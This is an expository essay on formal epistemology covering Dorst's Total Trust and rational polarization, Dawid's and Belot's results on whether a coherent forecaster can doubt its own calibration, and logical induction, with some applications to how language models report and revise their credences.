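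For a single claim, this means that if you learn that the other's credence is at least 70%, yours should become at least 70%. Likewise, if you learn that the other's credence is at most 40%, yours should become at most 40%.

Someone with a credence of 0.5 in *a* can meet this condition toward the modest agent of the first model. If she learns that the agent's credence in *a* is at least 0.7, she becomes certain of *a*, which meets the condition because 1 is above 0.7. If she learns that it is at least 0.4, she learns nothing new and stays at 0.5, which is above 0.4.

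The condition's limit of one threshold at a time matters because two thresholds together can determine the agent's credences exactly, and Reflection fails for exact values. Samet's version of Reflection also uses "at least", but it allows several thresholds at once. Suppose she learns that the agent's credence in a is at least 0.4 and its credence in b is at least 0.6. Only world b fits, so her credence in a falls to zero, below the 0.4 that Samet's condition requires.

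The condition also has to cover every quantity, not just every claim. Dorst had earlier proposed a version for claims and conditional claims only, and had conjectured that it was enough. *Deference Done Better* refutes the conjecture with three worlds. The person deferring gives them 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, and the other's possible credences are these:

| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
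| If world 1 is actual | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| If world 2 is actual | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| If world 3 is actual | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

She passes the test on every claim. But suppose she is offered a gamble that pays $29 in world 1, loses $3 in world 2 and loses $13 in world 3. The gamble has a positive expected value on every row of the table, so the other would accept it in every world. By her own credences, the gamble loses 26 cents on average. She therefore has good reason not to let the other gamble for her, even though she trusts its credence in each claim.

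### Decisions and accuracy

Total Trust is equivalent to each of two conditions whose importance is easier to see. The first is that, for any decision, you would rather have it made using the other's credences than using your own present ones. The second is that you expect the other's estimates to be at least as accurate as yours by every proper score.

One direction of the link between Total Trust and decisions is easy to show. Suppose Total Trust fails for some X and t, so that when the other's estimate of X is at least t, you expect X to be worth less than t. Now suppose the other must choose between X and a sure payment that is just below t but above what you expect X to be worth in those cases. It will pick X exactly when its estimate is at least t, and you expect it to lose money by doing so. You would therefore rather take the payment yourself than let the other choose. The converse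 is much harder to prove.

If you prefer another agent's credences for all decisions, you also prefer them for accuracy, because reporting a number for a proper score is itself a decision. But preferring them on a single proper score, even the Brier score, doesn't mean you prefer them for all decisions. Suppose you have a credence of 0.8 in a, and the modest agent has 0.7 if a is true and 0.4 if it isn't. You expect a Brier score of 0.16 from your own credence and 0.104 from the agent's, which is better because lower scores are more accurate. But you would accept a bet that wins $1 if a is true and loses $3 if it isn't, since you expect to gain 20 cents. The agent would always decline, because accepting requires a credence above 0.75, so you would rather decide on this bet yourself.

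Dorst and colleagues also give a direct test with two conditions. Your credences must be a weighted average of those the agent might have. Each set of credences the agent might have must also be a weighted average of what it would become if the agent learned that it was the actual one, and the alternatives it leaves open. For example, P_a gives 0.7 to a, which is halfway between the 1 it would give after the agent learned this and the 0.4 that P_b gives. In two-world models with a modest agent, the test requires the agent's credence in a to be higher in a than in b, and yours to be between the two, inclusive. The agent that always gives 0.2 to the truth fails the test whatever your credences are.

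These results cover only models with finitely many worlds. Such models can represent probabilities stated in whole percentage points about a fixed list of claims, but not every case a philosopher might want to consider.

The two-world cases compare as follows. All four satisfy New Reflection, and none satisfies Reflection.

| Later credence in a (if true / if false) | Present credence in a | Expected later credence | Expected Brier score, present credence | Expected Brier score, later credence | Total Trust |
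|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 / 0.4 | 0.571 | 0.571 | 0.245 | 0.120 | Holds |
| 0.7 / 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.125 | Holds |
| 0.7 / 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.104 | Fails |
| 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.64 | Fails |

### A predictable shift worth having

The second row of that table is the important one. Someone with a credence of 0.5 in a expects a later credence of

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55

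Her credence in a is 0.5, and she can predict that it will rise to 0.7 if a is true and fall to 0.4 if a is false. She therefore expects it to rise by five points on average, which violates the expected-posterior constraint. Yet she would be foolish to refuse the change, because it moves her credence toward the truth in either case and halves her expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.125 (lower is better). It would also be foolish to move to 0.55 now, since that would raise her expected score today from 0.25 to 0.2525.

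Dorst and colleagues make the same point with later credences of 0.9 and 0.2, which also average 0.55. Nobody in these cases takes a drug or forgets anything. The shift is upward because the person forming the later credence is better at recognizing a than b.

A bookmaker can still take her money. Today she sells him a 50-cent ticket that pays $1 if a is true. Later she buys it back at the price her new credence makes fair, which is 70 cents in a and 40 cents in b. A side bet at even odds pays her 15 cents in a and costs her 15 cents in b. She loses 5 cents in both worlds. Timothy Williamson showed that modest agents can expect to lose money in this way, and Nilanjan Das showed that they can be certain to lose it.

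Dorst and colleagues are inclined to think that such losses don't prove irrationality, because she faces a different option in each world, buying the ticket for 70 cents in one and for 40 cents in the other. If the bookmaker had to fix the buyback price in advance, say at 60 cents, she would buy in a and lose 10 cents, and decline in b, where the ticket is worthless and she keeps her 50 cents. They prove that nobody can build a sure loss out of fixed options against someone who satisfies Total Trust, though they add that the question needs more discussion. Their reply has some force here, because the bookmaker has to know her later credence to set his price, and anyone who knows that credence knows which world is actual.

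Bernhard Salow drew the opposite lesson in 2018. He argued that nobody should be able to plan an inquiry that she expects to favor a particular claim, and that banning such inquiries rules out modesty. Dorst lists several replies. Dmitri Gallow traces the problem to Salow's assumption that rational credences always come from conditioning a known prior on evidence. Das counts an inquiry as biased only if it is guaranteed to raise the credence. This one isn't, because the credence falls in b. Dorst himself replies that an inquiry can be biased in Salow's sense and still be expected to improve accuracy on every claim, and it is hard to see why anyone should avoid such an inquiry.

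### Rational polarization and its critics

Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, applies this to politics and everyday opinion. People can often predict which way their own views will move, for instance when they choose their company or their news. Standard Bayesian assumptions imply that such predictable shifts must be irrational. Dorst rejects those assumptions and argues that the shifts can be rational when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that the rational response to it isn't obvious. He proves that if updating must be worth having for every decision, ambiguity is necessary and sufficient for predictable shifts to be rational.

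The two-world model shows how it could make people's credences diverge. Suppose a second person also starts at 0.5, but is better at recognizing b. Her credence in a will be 0.6 if a is true and 0.3 if it is false, or 0.45 on average. Both people can foresee that their credences will end up ten points apart on average, and both expect a Brier score of 0.125.

Dorst's example of ambiguous evidence is a word puzzle. Haley sees a string of letters that can be completed to make a word if a fair coin lands heads, and one that can't if it lands tails. She has seven seconds to look and then writes down her credence in heads. If she finds a word, she knows the coin landed heads, but failing to find one is hard to interpret. Dorst claims that her credence should therefore rise a lot on average if the coin landed heads and fall only a little if it landed tails, so her expected credence in heads is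 above one half. He also reports an experiment that supports the polarizing effect of such searches, and simulations that use this effect to explain confirmation bias and how groups become more extreme.

On the usual Bayesian view, Haley should take the most detailed question about her evidence that she can always answer, and conditionalize on the answer. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends this view. Suppose she can always tell whether she has found a word, and finds one in 60% of the strings that have one. With probability 0.3 she finds a word and becomes certain of heads. With probability 0.7 she doesn't, and her credence in heads should fall to 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.29. Her average credence is then 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (0.2 / 0.7) = 0.5, the same as before she looked.

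That calculation is correct if "found a word or didn't" is all the evidence Haley has. But she may also have a hunch that some string looks promising, without knowing how much weight the hunch deserves. The critic can include the hunch among the things Haley knows about herself, and the average will match again if she also knows how such hunches relate to the truth. Dorst's argument requires that introspection can't tell her everything about what her evidence supports. That seems likely for people, at least sometimes. It doesn't follow that ambiguity explains much of the polarization we see, since ordinary bias predicts shifts in the same direction.

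### What an uncertain system can say about itself

Suppose a system is in world a of the first model, and is modest in the literal sense. It answers 70% when asked for the probability of a, 61% when asked for its expected credence in a, and 70% when asked how likely it is that its credence in a is exactly 0.7. All three answers follow from the same row of the table, so the gap between 70% and 61% isn't incoherence, though a researcher might take it for that. The system can't coherently have a credence of 0.7 in a while being certain that it has that credence, because it knows that a is true whenever its credence in a is 0.7.

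For the same reason, learning its exact credence would change the system's credence. If an accurate instrument displayed 0.7, the system would infer that a is actual and become certain. The display would still be correct about the credence the system had before reading it.

Two worlds make this look more dramatic than it need be. Dorst (2018), in *Higher-Order Uncertainty*, gives a gentler example about his confidence in the thesis of his own paper. The credence his evidence supports is either 0.7 or 0.6, and he isn't sure which. The possible credences are:

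| | Thesis true, 0.7 supported | Thesis true, 0.6 supported | Thesis false, 0.7 supported | Thesis false, 0.6 supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If evidence supports 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| If evidence supports 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

If he is at 0.7 and learns that 0.7 is exactly what his evidence supports, his credence should rise to 0.60 / 0.75, or 0.8. If he is at 0.6 and learns that 0.6 is exactly right, it should fall to 0.20 / 0.50, or 0.4. The higher credence is more likely to be right if the thesis is true, so learning which credence is right gives him evidence about the thesis. This is why he should change his credence even after learning that it was exactly right, which seems strange. Dorst explains that if the right credence tends to be higher for true claims, then learning that it has the lowest value you thought possible is evidence against the claim.

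A report with only one bound, such as "I'm at least 60% confident", is safer than an exact one, such as "I'm exactly 70% confident", which may stop being true once the system has taken it in. In both models the agent satisfies Total Trust toward its own credences, so if it learns that its credence in a claim is at least 0.6, its new credence will also be at least 0.6.

A number that a language model has just written is an imperfect reading of its credence. How much the model should learn from that number depends on how closely its written numbers follow its credences. If they follow closely, a modest model that writes 70% and then sees the same question again in the same conversation may have good reason to answer differently. It would be wrong to penalize the change as instability without checking whether the second answer is better.

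A system may instead be certain of its own credence and uncertain only whether the evidence supports it. For example, it may have a credence of 70% in a claim while leaving open that its evidence supports only 40%. Being shown its credence again gives it no new information, so it has a reason to revise that credence only when it learns something about what the evidence supports.

### When drift is a fault

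An average shift from 0.5 to 0.55 doesn't show whether a system has updated badly. Compare two systems that both start at 0.5 on a large set of claims, half of which are true. One moves to 0.7 on the true claims and 0.4 on the false ones. The other moves to 0.55 on all of them. Both have the same average drift, but the first system's Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.125, while the second's worsens slightly to 0.2525. A researcher has to match the later credences with the outcomes to tell the systems apart.

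So modesty can justify only drift that makes the credences more accurate. It probably doesn't justify the drift that He and colleagues measured in models' written reasoning, because that drift tended to go with worse Brier scores.

Better accuracy doesn't prove that modesty caused the drift, either. Dorst and colleagues describe a case with four equally likely worlds, in which the later self always knows its own credences. A claim is true in the first two worlds, and the later credences in it are, in order, 1, 0.6, 0.6 and 0. The present credence is 0.5 and the expected later credence is 0.55, as before, and the expected Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.13. But here the drift comes from an ordinary error, because the claim is true only half the time when the later credence is 0.6.

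A researcher could separate the two explanations by showing the system its own later credence and asking again. A coherent modest system that starts at 0.5, and whose later credence is 0.7 or 0.4, should move to 1 or 0 on seeing that number. These average 0.5, so the drift should disappear. The system that already knew it was at 60% learns nothing new from the number, so its drift should remain. Testing a language model would also require a control in which the displayed number comes from somewhere else, because models may move toward any number in the prompt.

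## Whether a coherent system can doubt its own calibration

A system can know exactly what its credences are and still doubt whether its 70% claims come true 70% of the time. But in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Philip Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster who learns how each forecast turned out must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. Philosophers disagree about whether this certainty is a fault.

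### Dawid's theorem

Dawid's forecaster never forgets anything and starts with a single probability distribution over everything it might ever learn. Each day it forecasts an event for the next day, such as rain, then learns whether the event happened and conditionalizes.

To test the forecaster's calibration, a tester picks certain days and compares the average forecast for those days with the share on which it rained. The ordinary test picks days with forecasts close to some value, such as 70%, but the tester can use any rule that relies only on what the forecaster knew before the outcome. Without that restriction, the tester could pick only the dry days. The forecaster gives probability 1 to the claim that, if the rule picks infinitely many days, the gap between the average forecast and the share of rainy days among those picked shrinks to zero.

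The argument uses each day's surprise, which is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the forecast. The forecast is the forecaster's probability given all its information, so under the forecaster's own probabilities the expected surprise is zero, whatever the earlier surprises were. Surprises on different days are therefore uncorrelated and tend to cancel out. Each surprise has a variance of at most 1/4, so the average of N surprises has a variance of at most 1/(4N). For 10,000 forecasts, the standard deviation of the average is at most half a percentage point.

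This shows that a large gap becomes less and less likely, but not that large gaps eventually stop appearing. To prove that they do, Dawid divides the first surprise by 1, the second by 2 and so on, and adds the results. The variance of the total never exceeds ¼ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), which is π²/24, or about 0.41. A standard theorem about martingales then implies that the total converges to a finite value with probability 1. Whenever it does, the average of the surprises goes to zero.

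All these probabilities are the forecaster's own, so other people can think the forecaster is wrong. In a comment on Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane imagined someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person is coherent, but Kadane would expect something the person considered impossible to happen within a few days.

### A fair coin that the system has ruled out

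Suppose a system is certain that a coin lands heads either 1/3 or 2/3 of the time, and starts with even odds between the two. Each head doubles the odds in favor of 2/3, and each tail halves them. If d is the number of heads so far minus the number of tails, the system's forecast for heads on the next toss is

1/3 + 1/3 × 2^d / (1 + 2^d)

This is 50% when d is 0, 60% when d is 2 and 66% when d is 6.

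Suppose that the coin is fair. After 10,000 tosses, the difference d has a standard deviation of 100, so it is rarely close to zero, and there is about a 96% chance that the next forecast is within one percentage point of 1/3 or 2/3. With probability 1, d also changes sign infinitely often, so the system keeps switching between near-certainty in one false hypothesis and near-certainty in the other. It makes infinitely many forecasts near 67% and near 33%, but heads come up half the time in both groups, so these forecasts stay about 17 points off forever.

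The system gave a probability of 0 to the share of heads approaching one half. If the chance of heads is 1/3, the share approaches 1/3 with probability 1, and likewise for 2/3. Approaching one half therefore has probability 0 in both cases, and so 0 overall.

Even a small initial credence in the fair coin would have prevented this. Suppose the system had given it 1% and then seen 50 heads in 100 tosses. That result is about 361 times as likely with a fair coin as with either biased one, so the system's credence in the fair coin would have risen to 78%. More generally, Dawid shows that, under mild conditions, forecasts become actually calibrated if the forecaster's prior covers a set of hypotheses that includes the true one.

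Adding hypotheses doesn't solve the problem for good. Suppose a system allows every chance of heads from 0 to 1 but assumes that the tosses are independent, when each toss actually matches the one before it 80% of the time. Heads still come up half the time overall, so the forecasts settle near 50% and pass the ordinary calibration test. But on tosses that follow a head, heads come up 80% of the time, and the system gave this mismatch with its forecasts a probability of 0 too.

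Dawid doubted that any coherent prior could avoid all such failures, and Oakes (1985) proved that none can. Belot, in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013), explains this with an imaginary opponent who controls the weather and makes it snow exactly when the forecast probability of snow is below 50%. Every forecast is then off by at least 50 percentage points.

### Whether the certainty is a fault

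Dawid found his result troubling. Suppose that each day a forecaster names a temperature that it thinks tomorrow's high has a 50% chance of exceeding. By its own probabilities, these events are like independent tosses of a fair coin. If the high exceeds the named temperature on 80% of days over several years, a coherent forecaster has to treat this as a fluke and still expect 50% in the future. Dawid was attracted to Cromwell's rule, the principle that nobody should give probability 0 to a serious possibility. Miscalibration is a serious possibility for any real forecaster, so he came to doubt that coherence is the right standard in every case.

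Kadane replied that the theorem is about an infinite future, in which it isn't unreasonable to expect to learn everything that can be learned. No finite record can contradict a claim about a limit, but the forecaster is also very sure about finite records. Before the first toss, the two-coin system assigns a probability of less than one in a trillion to getting between 45% and 55% heads in the first 1,000 tosses. With a fair coin, that result is almost certain.

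Belot sharpens the complaint by asking how large the set of failures is. He uses a game in which two players build an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, taking turns to add a block of any finite length. The first player tries to make the finished sequence belong to a given set, and the second tries to keep it out. If the second player has a strategy that always wins, mathematicians call the set meagre and treat the sequences outside it as typical.

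The second player can keep the sequence out of the set on which a given forecaster is calibrated. On each of her turns, she copies the opponent who controls the snow until the average error on either the high-forecast or the low-forecast days exceeds 25 points. She can do this whatever the first player adds, so the two average errors do not both converge to zero. Every forecaster is therefore miscalibrated on typical sequences, yet a coherent forecaster gives those sequences a total probability of 0.

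In *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), Belot (2013) argues that this rules out a reasonable kind of modesty. Someone choosing a prior might think that it is the best one for the problem but has some chance of failing in the long run. Once she adopts a prior, she can no longer think it has any chance of failing, and adjusting it only changes which sequences it fails on. The paper and the replies to it are mostly about a related theorem, under which a coherent agent must be certain that its credences will converge to the truth.

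Kadane returned to the subject in 2018 with Cisewski and other colleagues in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, which argues that Belot's measure of size gives absurd results. The sequences in which the share of heads approaches one half form a meagre set. Anyone who is sure that a coin is fair gives that set probability 1, so by this measure she is immodest. A stricter version of the standard, which the paper also attributes to Belot, requires her to give probability 0 to every meagre set. She must then be certain that the share of heads will swing forever between values near 0 and values near 1, which is not a modest opinion.

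This is a strong objection to using meagre sets as a standard for credences, but Belot's complaint doesn't depend on them. The complaint holds if rationality should permit someone to think she might fail in the long run and a single prior of the usual kind rules out thinking so.

Cisewski and colleagues prefer to judge modesty by whether people can resolve their disagreements through shared evidence. They use a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. If two agents agree about which events have probability 0, each is certain that the largest difference between their credences will shrink to zero as they see the same data. The two-coin system and an observer who gives the fair coin 1% don't agree about which events have probability 0, and if the coin is fair they will never converge. The standard therefore reveals what is wrong with the two-coin system, but only by comparing it with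 an observer who has a better prior.

### Two ways to give up the certainty

*Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022) describes two kinds of Bayesian whom the guarantee of convergence does not cover. One kind rejects countable additivity, the rule that for an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities. Without this rule, someone can be certain that a coin will change its behavior at some toss while giving probability 0 to the change happening at any particular toss. Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, two founders of the subjective theory of probability, did not require the rule.

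Elga argued in 2016 that an agent can coherently expect to be misled. As Cisewski and colleagues describe his example, an agent thinks that the long-run share of heads in a series of coin tosses will be either 10% or 90%, with equal probability. But it expects any finite number of tosses to look like the opposite case, so a long record with about 90% heads makes it confident that the long-run share is 10%. If the share does approach 90%, the agent will eventually see such records and become confident of the wrong answer.

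Cisewski and colleagues reply that the agent in effect believes the coin will switch from one bias to the other at some toss, and is always certain that the switch is still to come. So at every stage it expects its current opinion about the long run to be correct. They think this makes the agent unable to learn about the switch rather than humble. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) also denies that such credences are modest. Elga can answer that he only needed to show that coherence permits humility, not that these credences are sensible.

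Dropping countable additivity makes little difference to how much an agent can doubt its calibration. Even without this assumption, the bound of 1/(4N) on the variance holds for any finite number of forecasts. An agent could doubt its calibration in the infinite limit and still have to be nearly certain of its calibration over the next 10,000 forecasts.

The other way out is to have imprecise credences, represented by a set of probability functions instead of one. Weatherson (2015), in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, considers an agent who sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and wonders whether it repeats a single block forever. The agent is open-minded if, whatever it has seen, more evidence could move its credence to either side of one half. Belot showed that an open-minded agent with a single prior must be certain that its credence will settle on the right side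 of one half, although typical sequences would make it keep switching sides forever.

Weatherson starts with one such prior and lists some of the sequences that would make it change sides forever. Each function in his set gives half its weight to this prior and divides the other half among the listed sequences in its own way. If the true sequence is on the list, some functions will have given it no weight, so they keep changing sides and the set never settles. Every function gives a probability of one half to the true sequence being on the list, and therefore at least a 50% chance to the set failing. Weatherson shows that the set is also open-minded.

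He admits that this modesty disappears once the data show a clear enough repetition, that it covers only one question, and that nobody rational would have these credences. He replies that the example only has to show that modesty and open-mindedness are compatible, which it does.

An imprecise agent can also doubt the calibration of its reports. Suppose its credences are represented by two probability functions. One assigns probability 1 to a coin having a 1/3 chance of heads, the other assigns probability 1 to a 2/3 chance, and the agent always reports the midpoint, 50%. Under both functions, the reports will, with probability 1, be about 17 percentage points off in the long run. Dawid's theorem still applies to each function's own forecasts, but the agent reports neither set of forecasts.

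### Calibration without a correct prior

A forecaster can also guarantee calibration without any beliefs about the weather. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who supplies the data. The opponent can always find a sequence on which a forecaster that doesn't randomize will be miscalibrated, but a forecaster that randomizes can get as close to calibration as it likes on any sequence. This result requires the opponent to choose the weather before seeing the result of the random draw. Otherwise, as Belot notes, the opponent could respond to the forecast each day and still win.

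A simple method shows why randomizing helps. The forecaster forecasts only 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and keeps a record for each value. Suppose it has rained on four more of the 40% days than the forecasts implied, and on four fewer of the 50% days. The forecaster tosses a fair coin to choose between 40% and 50%. If it rains, a forecast of 40% increases the excess by 0.6, while a forecast of 50% reduces the shortfall by 0.5. If it stays dry, a forecast of 40% reduces the excess by 0.4, while a forecast of 50% increases the shortfall by 0.5. In both cases, the total error grows by 0.05 on average.

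The opponent gains nothing by choosing one kind of weather over the other. With values one point apart instead of ten, the growth would be only 0.005 per forecast. The forecaster can always find two suitable neighboring values, because it can't rain less often than a forecast of 0% or more often than a forecast of 100%.

Gupta and Ramdas (2022) prove in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that the best error rate such strategies can guarantee in general is proportional to 1/√T after T forecasts, so halving the error takes four times as many forecasts. Vovk strengthened the original result by showing that randomized forecasts can pass any given statistical test, not just calibration tests.

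This forecaster would do better than the two-coin system on a fair coin, because its forecasts would have to be close to 50%. But being calibrated doesn't make it informative, and if it tosses a coin to choose between forecasting 40% and 50%, the number it picks is not its credence in rain.

### What "I may be miscalibrated" can mean

A coherent system can doubt its own calibration over a limited number of forecasts. If it makes 100 forecasts of exactly 70% and learns each outcome before making the next, it should give about a 2% chance to 60 or fewer of the events happening. With 1,000 such forecasts, the chance of 600 or fewer is about one in a hundred billion.

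A coherent system can also predict that its forecasts will be miscalibrated if a hypothesis to which it assigns low probability is true. The system that gives a 1% probability to the coin being fair predicts that its early forecasts will be too extreme if the coin is fair. It also predicts that, in that case, it will learn that the coin is fair and correct its forecasts.

A system that doesn't learn the outcomes can doubt its long-run calibration. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, show that such a forecaster expects to be calibrated on a set of similar events only if it treats them as independent. Suppose a system gives 70% to each of many claims in a field. It thinks 80% of them are true if it understands the field well and 60% if it doesn't, and it considers the two cases equally likely. Its credence in each claim should then be 70%, yet it is certain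 that the share of true claims won't be 70%. If it learned the outcomes one by one, it would find out which case it was in and move its later forecasts toward 80% or 60%.

A system with a single precise prior of the usual kind can't give positive probability to the more specific possibility that it will stay miscalibrated forever despite learning every outcome and conditionalizing on it. The two-coin system also can't doubt whether it has wrongly excluded the true hypothesis, because it gives that possibility probability 0.

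Dawid recommends that a forecaster treat its own probabilities as doctors would treat a statistical system for diagnosis, using them while they work and changing them when their record is poor. Changing a prior this way isn't conditionalizing, so it makes the forecaster incoherent, and Dawid concedes that it may not improve the forecasts. He thinks the dilemma is harmless for a constructed system, since nobody regarded the system as infallible. The people who run it can doubt its calibration even if its own probabilities assign zero probability to its being miscalibrated.

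A language model isn't necessarily the kind of forecaster Dawid describes. Kadane pointed out that no person could list everything they might learn, decide in advance how to respond to it all, and never forget any of it. A language model usually gets no feedback on how its forecasts turned out, its stated credences vary with the wording of the prompt, and it may not conditionalize. If it assigns a 20% chance that its stated probabilities are always ten points higher than the evidence supports, it can coherently assign the same chance that it is miscalibrated in the long run.

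Almost any forecaster could truthfully say "I may be miscalibrated", so the statement isn't very informative without numbers. A developer could check a claim such as "about 80% of my 90% forecasts on this subject come true" against a log. But under Roush's rule, a model that believes this should state 80% instead of 90%.

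## Credences that change by thinking, and claims about one's own credence

Dawid's forecaster changes its credences only when it learns what the weather was. A language model can also change a credence by working something out. Suppose someone asks a model how likely it is that 8,633 is prime. The model finds that no prime up to 17 divides it. About 60% of numbers of roughly this size that pass the same check are prime, so the model states 0.6. It then tries larger primes and finds that 89 × 97 = 8,633. Its credence falls to 0, although nobody has told it anything new.

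The 0.6 was a sensible answer at the time, but the standard derivation of Reflection doesn't cover it, because the derivation is about an agent that could never have given that answer.

### The agent that already knows

If A implies B, a coherent agent's credence in B must be at least as high as its credence in A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a coherent agent must be at least as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. Likewise, a coherent agent gives 8,633 no chance of being prime, however little time it has had to think.

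The derivation of Reflection averages over the evidence that the agent might get. Here the evidence would be "89 divides 8,633". A coherent agent gives this probability 1 from the start, so conditioning on it changes nothing, and Reflection holds trivially for arithmetic. The derivation therefore doesn't show what a model with a credence of 0.6 should expect its credence to be after more calculation.

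The betting argument doesn't help either, because it rules out the 0.6 itself. A bookmaker who can factor 8,633 sells the model a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if the number is prime, and keeps the money. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) credits Ellery Eells with the general point that nobody is safe from a Dutch book without knowing all of logic, because a bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the other person doesn't.

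Still, something like the expected-posterior constraint seems right for a reasoner with logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that calculation could settle. If the model stated a credence of 0.6 but expected its credence to be 0.8 on average after finishing the calculation, it would again be fair to ask why it didn't give a higher number now.

### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

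Garrabrant and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) keep the betting argument but limit the bookmaker's computing power. They treat credences as prices. A share in a sentence φ pays $1 if φ is true, and on each day n the reasoner sets a price P_n(φ) at which it must both buy and sell. A theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proven sentences. The bookmaker's role is taken by traders, which are programs that decide each day what to buy and sell at the current prices. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to compute its strategy for day n is at most polynomial in n.

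A trader exploits the prices if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. To value its holdings, we consider every assignment of true and false that fits what the prover has proven so far. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. It risks 50 cents a day for the finite number of days until the proof appears, then gains 50 cents a day forever.

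A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits its prices. The bookmaker who can factor 8,633 makes 60 cents only once, which doesn't count as exploitation. But if the reasoner kept pricing bets that a number is prime at 60 cents, even when a quick check shows the number is composite, a trader that ran the check every day would make money without limit. The prices must therefore eventually reflect every pattern that an efficient program can find and keep betting on.

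Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can meet this standard. Each day, it combines a growing number of efficient traders, each with a budget, into one. It then looks for prices at which the combined trader makes almost no profit, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices exist as long as the traders' orders change continuously with the prices, without sudden jumps.

The resulting prices can become accurate long before proofs are found. If an efficient program can list provable sentences φ₁, φ₂ and so on, the price of φ_n on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if φ_n isn't proved until long after day n. If no efficient program can find a pattern in which sentences are true, the price approaches the overall frequency of true ones. For example, if some very late digits of π are unpredictable in this sense, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

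Calibration is harder to guarantee, because even the right credences can turn out badly calibrated. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each cluster is entirely true or entirely false, depending on whether some very late digit of π is even. A reasoner that can't predict the digits should give every sentence 50%, and may see a billion true sentences in a row. A logical inductor's average error is guaranteed to approach zero only if the share of true sentences converges, or if an efficient program can check each answer before the next prediction is due. Dawid's forecaster always learned each answer in time.

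### What a logical inductor expects of its own prices

The prices are the output of a program, so claims about them are arithmetic claims and have prices too. Below, φ₁, φ₂ and so on are any sentences that an efficient program can list, and ≈ means that the difference between the two sides shrinks to zero as n grows. E_n("X") is the value the reasoner expects X to have, according to its prices on day n. The reasoner can expect a value for X without having calculated X.

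The introspection theorem concerns present prices. Take a range from a to b and a small margin δ. Then

if a + δ < P_n(φ_n) < b − δ, then P_n("a < P_n(φ_n) < b") > 1 − ε

and if P_n(φ_n) is below a − δ or above b + δ, the same claim has a price below ε. Both δ and ε shrink to zero as n grows. With a margin of one percentage point, for instance, a reasoner at 62% is nearly certain that it is between 55% and 65%. At 64.9% it is too close to the edge for any guarantee. A related theorem is that P_n(φ_n) ≈ E_n("P_n(φ_n)"). Dorst's modest agent had a credence of 70% and expected to find that it had 61%, and in a logical inductor gaps like this eventually close.

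The theorem of no expected net update concerns later prices:

P_n(φ_n) ≈ E_n("P_{f(n)}(φ_n)")

Here f(n) is some later day, such as 2n. The present credence equals the expected later credence, up to an error that vanishes. This is the expected-posterior constraint applied to credences that change through thinking. A trader would enforce it by profiting from violations. If φ costs 60 cents today and the reasoner expects a later price of 70 cents, the trader buys a share for 60 cents and sells a promise to pay the later price for 70 cents. On the later day, it sells the share, uses the proceeds to keep the promise, and is 10 cents ahead whatever that price is.

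A reasoner can satisfy this constraint and still think its later self will be hopeless. Garrabrant and colleagues describe one that gives φ 50% and is sure that it will later calculate the answer but then become certain of the opposite. Its expected later credence is 50%, as the constraint requires. The self-trust theorem rules this out:

E_n("φ_n × w") ≳ p × E_n("w")

In this formula, φ_n counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and w is a weight that depends on the later price. The weight is 0 if the later price is p or less, rises in a straight line to 1 at p + δ, and stays at 1 above that. With p at 70% and δ at two points, a later price of 71% has a weight of one half. The symbol ≳ means that any shortfall on the left shrinks to zero. Dividing both sides by the expected weight gives, roughly,

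P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p

So if the reasoner supposes that it will later be more than 95% sure of φ, it should be at least 95% sure of φ on that supposition, even if it now thinks φ unlikely. Total Trust requires nearly the same of a single claim. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a version for other quantities with values between 0 and 1, which allows weights that pick out a blurred band of later credences. If the reasoner supposes that its later credence will be close to 60%, its present credence on that supposition should also be close to 60%. Van Fraassen's Reflection therefore still holds when the exact value is blurred, except that the theorem guarantees nothing if the expected weight shrinks to zero.

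### A sentence about its own probability

The blurring is there because of sentences like L, which reads "The probability of L is below one half." Gödel's diagonal lemma guarantees that arithmetic contains such sentences once it can describe the reasoner's probabilities.

Let L be the claim that a reasoner's credence in L is below one half, and suppose the reasoner knows that this credence is exactly r. If r is below one half, the reasoner can see that L is true, so its credence should be 1. If r is one half or more, it can see that L is false, so its credence should be 0. In both cases the credence it should have differs from r, so there is no credence in L that it can know exactly and honestly report. Some self-fulfilling predictions, by contrast, have several honest reports.

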